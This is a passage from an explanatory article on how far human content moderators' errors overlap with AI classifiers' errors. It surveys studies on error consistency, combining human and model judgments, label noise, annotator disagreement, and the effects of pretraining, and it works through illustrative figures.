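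Models that process both images and text came closest to people across moderate and severe distortion, but none matched people as well as people matched each other. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with newly designed distortions, reports consistencies between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45. If a person and a model each erred on 5 percent of images, both would err on 1 to 2.4 percent of them, so some current pairs of a person and a model might fail together as often as two people did in the 2020 data.

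All of these results come from object recognition, and people in the laboratory had only a fifth of a second to look. Given more time, they would probably make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones. A moderator has longer to look but must also apply a policy.

Deciding whether a portrait is real or AI-generated is closer to a moderator's job, and the answer is known from how the image was made. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares people with 19 models on the same images. In June 2026, the best models were about as accurate as adults in their twenties and thirties, and models released about four weeks later did better. But even the best of these newer models were more strongly biased toward one answer than any person was, and the models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. A model with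 a strong bias toward "real" would miss most of the fakes that people miss, whether or not the same portraits were difficult for it.

### Combining a person and a classifier

Differences between human and classifier errors are useful only if the method for combining their decisions makes use of them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* with 1,200 photographs at four levels of distortion. They collected about 29,000 judgments from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each judgment as low, medium or high, and compared these with the outputs of five image classifiers.

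The statistical model assumes that each judge has an underlying score for every label, and estimates how strongly two judges' scores correlate among items with the same true label. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. These are correlations between scores, so they aren't comparable with error consistency. As a rough illustration, suppose two checks miss 5 and 10 percent of harmful inputs, each missing those whose score falls below a cut-off, and their scores follow a joint normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.4, about 1.5 percent of harmful inputs would get past both checks, three times as many as if the checks' misses were independent.

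A second judge can help even if it is weaker than the first. Call a judge's strength the distance between its average scores for right and wrong labels, measured in standard deviations. Under the model of Steyvers and colleagues, combining two equally strong judges multiplies their strength by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. They use correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers to predict when a mixed pair wins. With these values, a second judge adds 23 percent for the mixed pair, 11 percent for two people and 8 percent for two classifiers.

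The advantage of a mixed pair shrinks if the two judges differ in strength. Under the same model, a person and a classifier do better than two such people only if the classifier is at least 79 percent as strong as the person, and better than two such classifiers only if the person is at least 72 percent as strong as the classifier. As predicted, mixed pairs in the experiment generally did best when the person and the classifier had similar accuracy, and a person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always beat two people.

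Much of the benefit depended on using both judges' confidence. On the most distorted images, combining only their chosen labels gave 63.6 percent accuracy. Adding both judges' confidence and correcting for each judge's habitual mistakes raised accuracy to 74.8 percent. A moderation system that blocks anything either check flags does not use this information. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the approach to people and language models, so researchers could estimate the same correlations for text.

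### Expert answers in content moderation

Harmful content rarely comes with a known answer, so someone has to supply one. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues at Zefr compared professional reviewers with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zefr works on brand safety, which means keeping ads away from content that advertisers want to avoid. The reviewers labeled 1,500 social media videos, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their labels to measure their accuracy.

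This is much closer to real moderation than a test with crowdworkers. The models also received instructions rather than training on the reviewers' labels, so they wouldn't have learned any shared errors from that dataset. But the study set out to compare accuracy and cost, not to count shared mistakes. The labels also cover more than harm. Of the 823 videos labeled risky, 306 were children's content, which is harmless in itself but off limits for an alcohol brand.

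To count joint misses from such a project, researchers would need the reviewer's original decision, the model's decision and the expert's answer for each video. The expert should judge each video without seeing either decision, since an expert who sees the reviewer's label first may simply confirm it.

Sending experts only the items on which the reviewer and the classifier disagree would save money, but the experts would see none of the harmful inputs that both missed, because both labeled those "harmless". In the example above, the reviewer and the classifier disagree on 10.8 percent of harmful inputs.

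Sampling from ordinary traffic avoids the blind spot but takes a lot of expert time. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful and 2.12 percent of that gets past both checks, experts would have to read about 94,000 randomly chosen items to find 20 joint misses. A test set of inputs already known to be harmful would need only about 940 items, but the result would then depend on how well the set represents what users send.

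Models with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, compares two language models, Llama and OLMo, and finds that one flags too much harmless content while the other misses harmful content. A single error consistency score for all items would combine these two kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* also tests whether giving people the items on which a model is least confident reduces the remaining automated errors, and finds that this depends on how reliably the model is less confident when it is wrong.

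DICES could provide a first estimate for chatbots because it has expert labels as well as many ratings of each conversation. When experts call a conversation unsafe, the share of raters who called it safe estimates how often a person would miss the problem. Averaging that share over the unsafe conversations that a guard model passes would give the chance that a person misses what the model missed, the figure needed for Strigini and colleagues' formula.

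## Whether the overlap comes from the items or from the labels

Counting the items that both a classifier and its human reviewers miss shows how much their errors overlap, but not how to reduce the overlap. If the classifier has learned its labelers' mistakes, a company can train it on one team's labels and hire reviewers from another. That won't help with a post shown without its thread, because no team can tell what the post means.

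In principle, one could measure both causes by keeping the posts and the reviewers the same and changing who labels the training data. The joint miss rates in this table are invented. Reviewers miss 5 percent of harmful posts and each classifier misses 10 percent, so if their misses were independent, the reviewers and a given classifier would miss the same post in 0.5 percent of cases.

| Who labeled the training data | Both miss |
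| --- | --- |
| The reviewers' own team | 2.0% |
| A separate team | 1.2% |
| Experts | 0.9% |

Switching to a separate team removes 0.8 percentage points, which came from mistakes peculiar to the first team. Expert labels remove another 0.3 points, from mistakes that both teams make. If the experts are right, the remaining 0.4 points above independence come from the posts themselves. (Real classifiers would also differ in overall accuracy, so the independent rate would have to be worked out separately for each.)

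Two 2026 experiments change the labels in this way, but for photographs and digits instead of harmful posts. Another design tests whether models that never trained on the labels in question still struggle with the items people find hard.

### Random and consistent mistakes

Whether a classifier copies a labeling mistake depends largely on whether the mistake follows a pattern. Suppose 100 training posts contain a coded slur, 70 with its common spelling and 30 with a rare one. All 100 are offensive, and one labeler judges each post.

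In the first case, labelers miss the slur 30 percent of the time, whatever the spelling. In the second, they always recognize the common spelling and never the rare one. In both cases, the classifier learns the most frequent label for each spelling. The classifier and a reviewer from the same team then judge new posts with the same mix of spellings as the training posts.

| | Random mistakes | Consistent mistakes |
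| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong training labels | 30% | 30% |
| Two labelers agree on a post | 58% | 100% |
| Classifier matches the team's labels on new posts | 70% | 100% |
| Classifier misses | 0% | 30% |
| Reviewer misses | 30% | 30% |
| Both miss | 0% | 30% |

If the reviewer's mistakes are random, most labels for each spelling are still right, so the classifier flags every post, including the ones the reviewer overlooks. If the mistakes are consistent, it learns to treat the rare spelling as harmless and misses the same posts as the reviewer. Yet agreement between labelers and accuracy on a test set, the two numbers a developer would normally check, are both better when the mistakes are consistent.

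In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta argued against the common rule of thumb in language research that labels are fit for use if a chance-corrected agreement score reaches 0.8, and tolerable from 0.67. They showed that machine learning can cope with lower agreement if the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, a classifier can learn the pattern, and its measured performance then looks better than it is. Models that predict each annotator's votes on toxic posts depend on such patterns.

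Random mistakes average out only when there are enough similar posts. If each label has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 22 percent chance that most of the labels on three similar posts are wrong. With 25 similar posts, the chance is about 2 percent. Random mistakes can therefore still mislead a classifier about a rare slur. Averaging also fails if labelers are only guessing, because about half the labels will be wrong no matter how many there are.

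### Training on one random vote at a time

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested what a network learns from individual votes. They used CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with about 51 votes each. At the start of each epoch, they gave every photograph a new label drawn at random from its votes.

Let $p_k$ be the share of votes for label $k$ and $q_k$ the probability the network gives it. Averaged over the random draws, the loss is

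$$\sum_k p_k(-\log q_k) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

which is the same as the loss for a soft label. It is lowest when $q_k = p_k$ for every label. If 70 percent of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30 percent call it a dog, the network should therefore settle near 0.7 for "cat". It then chooses the majority's answer, even though three in ten of the labels it saw were "dog".

The researchers trained the same type of network on several versions of the labels. The last column gives the rank correlation, on held-out photographs, between each network's predictive uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes.

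| Training labels | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 86% | 0.29 |
| Soft labels | 87% | 0.39 |
| One random vote per epoch | 87% | 0.39 |
| Random votes, with vote shares swapped between photographs | 12% | −0.01 |

About three quarters of the correlation remained when the network was trained on only the majority label, so most of it probably comes from the photographs. Training on the vote shares added the rest. As with the sentiment sentences in DynaSent, the vote shares changed the models' confidence more than their accuracy.

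Singh and Pakrashi's vision models, which were trained on a different set of photographs with one label each, provide some support for this. Their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.35 with the CIFAR-10H votes, about the same as for the network trained on the majority label from those votes. But people rarely disagree much about the CIFAR-10H photographs, so almost any team of annotators would label them similarly, and the comparison can't show what happens when two teams have different labeling habits.

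Accuracy in the last row of the table is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing because swapping the vote shares gives nearly every photograph the votes of an unrelated one, which leaves the classifier nothing to learn. Ordinary labeling errors are much milder, so this row is not evidence that random errors in general ruin a classifier. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande, the classifier mostly continued to give the false labels low probability.

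Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested how much the network depends on seeing several votes by keeping each randomly drawn label for 5, 10 or 50 epochs before drawing another. The loss, measured against the full human vote, rose from 0.50 with a new draw every epoch to 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67. Training lasted 200 epochs, so in the last case each photograph had at most four different votes. Most moderation datasets keep one fixed label per post, which gives a network more opportunity to memorize an accidental mistake.

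### The same digits with different labels

Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two causes better by changing where the labels came from. Both of their sets of digits already had labels that didn't depend on the roughly six people who annotated each image. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, the label is the digit the writer meant to write, so a 7 that looks like a 1 is still labeled 7. An older digit classifier had labeled the blended digits. The annotators' majority label differed from the existing one on about 3 percent of the handwritten images and 33 percent of the blended ones.

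The researchers trained networks on the existing labels and on the annotators' majority labels. The table gives the error rates of LeNet, the most accurate network, on new images. Each row uses the same kind of label for training and scoring, and the annotators' votes determine which images count as disputed.

| Images | Labels | Errors, unanimous images | Errors, disputed images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
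| Handwritten | Writer's intention | 6% | 28% |
| Handwritten | Annotators' majority | 6% | 26% |
| Blended | Older classifier | 10% | 12% |
| Blended | Annotators' majority | 8% | 39% |

The first row is good evidence that some overlap comes from the items. Neither the training nor the scoring used annotators' votes, so the network can't have copied the annotators, and the sampling of votes can't have produced the gap. Yet the network made over four times as many mistakes on the digits that divided people. A badly written 7 gives both people and networks little evidence of what the writer meant.

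The blended digits give the opposite result. The network classified disputed images almost as accurately as unanimous ones when the labels came from the older classifier, but it made five times as many errors on the disputed images when the labels came from annotators. The two simpler networks showed the same contrast. With so few votes per image, some of the 39 percent must be due to chance, but the images themselves were evidently not hard for a network to classify consistently.

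A plausible explanation is that one question about an image can be hard while another is easy. People can't agree which digit a blended image shows, but a network can learn how another network would label it, because that label depends only on the pixels. Similarly, it may be hard to judge whether a post violates a platform's policy but easy to predict its label if the labelers follow a cruder rule, such as marking every post with a certain word as offensive.

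In the same experiment, LeNet learned the mistakes of the older classifier that supplied its training labels instead of correcting them. It matched that classifier's labels on 88 percent of new disputed blends, but matched the annotators on only 56 percent. Across unanimous and disputed blends together, LeNet matched the annotators on roughly 60 percent, while the older classifier's labels matched them on about 67 percent.

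New annotators can correct mistakes that most people would recognize, but they help much less when people disagree about the answer. When LeNet was trained on the annotators' majority labels, its agreement with people rose from 78 to 93 percent on the unanimous blends, but only from 56 to 61 percent on the disputed ones. Soft labels raised agreement on the disputed blends to about 65 percent.

The three networks were small and started with no knowledge of digits, so they had learned nothing that could conflict with their labels. A large language model has already learned a great deal about insults before it is trained on a moderation dataset. It may therefore avoid some consistent labeling mistakes that a small network would copy, although it may also have learned the same mistakes from other text.

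### Exam questions and language models

Researchers can also use language models to test for overlap without training on anyone's labels for the task. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compares 21 models with students on medical licensing questions, an English reading test, and the verbal and math parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The difficulty of each question comes from field tests with students, over 300 for each medical question.

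The study measures two things that are easy to confuse. Each model first saw a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard the question was. The models then answered the questions, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers. A model could estimate difficulty well and still have trouble with entirely different questions from those that trouble students.

The rank correlation between a model's estimates and how difficult the questions were for students averaged 0.28. It was lowest on the medical questions (0.13) and highest on SAT math (0.41). GPT-4.1 did best overall, at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. Combining the best models' estimates on SAT math raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, so the estimates are somewhat useful.

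Difficulty measured from the models' own errors correlated with difficulty for students at 0.13 on the medical questions, about 0.3 on the two verbal tests and 0.39 on SAT math. The researchers describe these correlations as even worse than those for the estimates, but both sets average about 0.28.

Since the models didn't learn the answers from the students, the positive correlations suggest that some questions are hard for both. But the overlap is small, partly because the models did so well. For 76 percent of the medical questions, at least 90 percent of the models answered correctly. The same was true for 70 percent of the questions in the hardest third for students. The questions therefore varied little in how hard they were for the models, which limits how strongly that difficulty can correlate with difficulty for students.

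Of the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3 percent in any of the four tests were too hard for more than half of the models. The questions that most models failed were therefore rarely among the easiest for students. A weak correlation can obscure this pattern because it also reflects the questions that were hard for students but that the models solved.

The researchers also report a "machine consensus", meaning that the models' estimates of difficulty agreed with each other more than with the students' results. A company that uses a second model to predict which posts people will find hard may therefore get much the same wrong answer. But agreement between these estimates doesn't show that the models would fail on the same questions.

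The estimates also do not identify a model's own mistakes. When a model got one question right and another wrong, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56 percent of the time on average, where 50 percent is chance. The models were asked how hard the questions were, not whether they would get them wrong themselves, so this result does not show the lack of introspection that the researchers claim. It is still a reason not to use such estimates to decide which of a model's answers need review.

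### The same hard tasks but different hard items

The apparent overlap can also depend on whether one compares tasks or items. In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (Wu, 2026), two people and GPT-5.4 coded the same 300 lines of Chinese text. Each line contained a term based on a color word, such as the Chinese for "white-collar worker", and the coders recorded features such as its word class and connotation. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.88 across 12 features, but only 0.02 across the 300 lines.

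Wu's conclusion that the model is a largely independent additional voice doesn't follow for individual decisions. If some features are hard for both people and the model, the two will err on the same decisions more often than if their errors were independent, just as mixing lightly and heavily distorted photographs can produce extra joint errors. This can happen even when all lines are equally hard and there is therefore no correlation across lines. In moderation, a policy that is hard for both people and a classifier to apply could likewise cause extra joint misses.

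The correlation across lines may also be too low. Wu scored the model only on decisions where the two annotators agreed by the end, which excluded about 22 percent of the decisions on the ten features in the main test. The correlation therefore misses any overlap on the decisions that people couldn't settle. Each line also had only about eight scored decisions on average, which gives a rough measure of how hard the line was for the model.

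The shared difficulty across features seems to come partly from the instructions. The two annotators separately reviewed the decisions they had disagreed on. For the type of word to the left of the term, they resolved 163 of 237 disagreements, which suggests that many had been slips. For how far the term had become a fixed word, they resolved none of 130. Wu attributes this to an unclear definition, and GPT-5.4 had only the same written definitions to work from. Separate labeling teams would probably struggle with that definition too.

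### Using disagreement between models to find unclear rules

Changing the instructions tests this explanation more directly. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models from different companies classify what tutors were doing in transcripts of math lessons. The models chose among 30 labels, following an early version of the experts' written rules. The researchers sorted the labels into three groups by how much the models disagreed when at least one of them used that label. They then scored the models on 4,032 other remarks that two experts had labeled.

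Two experts also spent about three hours each labeling 120 remarks the models had disagreed on, and explained their choices. Another model used the explanations to rewrite the rules. The table gives F1 scores before and after the rewrite.

| How much the models disagreed | Early rules | Rewritten by a model alone | Rewritten with experts' explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
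| Moderately | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| A lot | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At least at the level of whole labels, the models made more mistakes where they disagreed more. On the labels with the most disagreement, their score almost doubled once the rules included the experts' reasoning, even though the remarks and models were the same. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank by more than half. Much of the difficulty must therefore have come from the rules rather than the remarks. The models' disagreement could show where the rules were unclear, but the experts were needed to establish which interpretation was right.

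However, the two experts who explained their choices had also supplied the labels used for scoring. Some of the gain may come from teaching the models those two people's habits. If so, the models could learn the experts' mistakes from the instructions, without any training on labels.

He and colleagues also didn't measure whether people disagreed about the same tutoring remarks as the models. If all six models make the same mistake on a remark, they show no disagreement about it. Models from different companies gave more varied answers than models from one company, so using them reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it.

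### Predicting what will divide people

A model that can predict which posts will divide annotators, without having seen any votes on them, must be drawing on the text and its general knowledge. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can make such predictions in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech from Gab, emotions in Reddit comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of annotators would choose a given label.

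They measured disagreement as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did, by multiplying the shares of votes for and against a label. On 1,000 random Gab posts, predicted and actual disagreement correlated at 0.46 for the best model given only instructions and, in some versions, a few examples. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human vote shares reached 0.55. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model had reached 0.47 on a different sample from the same corpus.

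Much of what divides people about hate speech therefore seems to be visible in the post. Other tasks were harder. For preferences between chatbot answers, the best correlation was only 0.23, and the small trained models did no better than chance.

Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems that have checkable answers, such as math and coding. On items that sharply divided people, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the real vote shares in only 18 percent of comparisons. On random items, the results were mixed. Asking an ordinary chat model to write out its reasoning usually helped, so the problem is probably the type of training rather than reasoning itself.

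The researchers then read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. A company that used such a reasoning model to choose posts for human review could miss many of the contested ones.

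Whether a model can predict how annotators split is a separate question from whether it makes mistakes on the items that split them. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60 percent of annotators choose one label. A model that chooses that label with complete certainty is right by the majority's standard, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40 percent who disagreed. A model could also predict the split perfectly and still pick the wrong label. The correlation of 0.46 supports the view that disagreement comes largely from the posts, but it isn't evidence that people and models mislabel the same ones.

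### What pretraining can hide

The labels for a task may have been in a model's pretraining data, the huge amount of text used in the first stage of training, even if nobody trained the model for that task. The Gab posts and their votes are public, and so are many exam questions. The labels in the tutoring experiment are less likely to have been included, because its experts produced them in 2026 from transcripts that the tutoring companies had shared with the researchers.

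Results can be distorted in either direction if the model saw the items or their labels in earlier training. A model that has memorized the answers to hard exam questions will answer them correctly, which hides any overlap there would otherwise have been with the questions students find hard. A model that has memorized moderation labels can repeat the labelers' mistakes, so overlap that comes from the labels will seem to come from the posts.

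A language model's general knowledge can also lead it to struggle with the same items as human annotators, even if it hasn't memorized any labels. Suppose a post uses a word as a coded slur, but most people who use that word online seem to mean it innocently. The model may learn the innocent meaning from the same text that misleads the annotators. Someone who knows the code could still recognize the slur from the post, so better-informed annotators could help. Overlap without shared labels therefore doesn't prove that an item is unclear to everyone.

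People also struggle with exam questions and judgments of harm for different reasons. A student usually misses a medical question because they don't know the answer, but a model trained on the textbooks will often get it right. When annotators disagree about whether a tweet is offensive, it is more often because they apply different standards than because they misunderstand it. Training on more text won't teach a model which standard a platform wants, so the small overlap on exams is weak evidence that the overlap in moderation will be small.

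A better test would use posts written after the model's training data ends. Two teams with different backgrounds and a group of experts would each label the same posts, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of labels. They could then compare the copies' mistakes with those of reviewers from each team and those of the original model, scoring them all against labels from a second group of experts.
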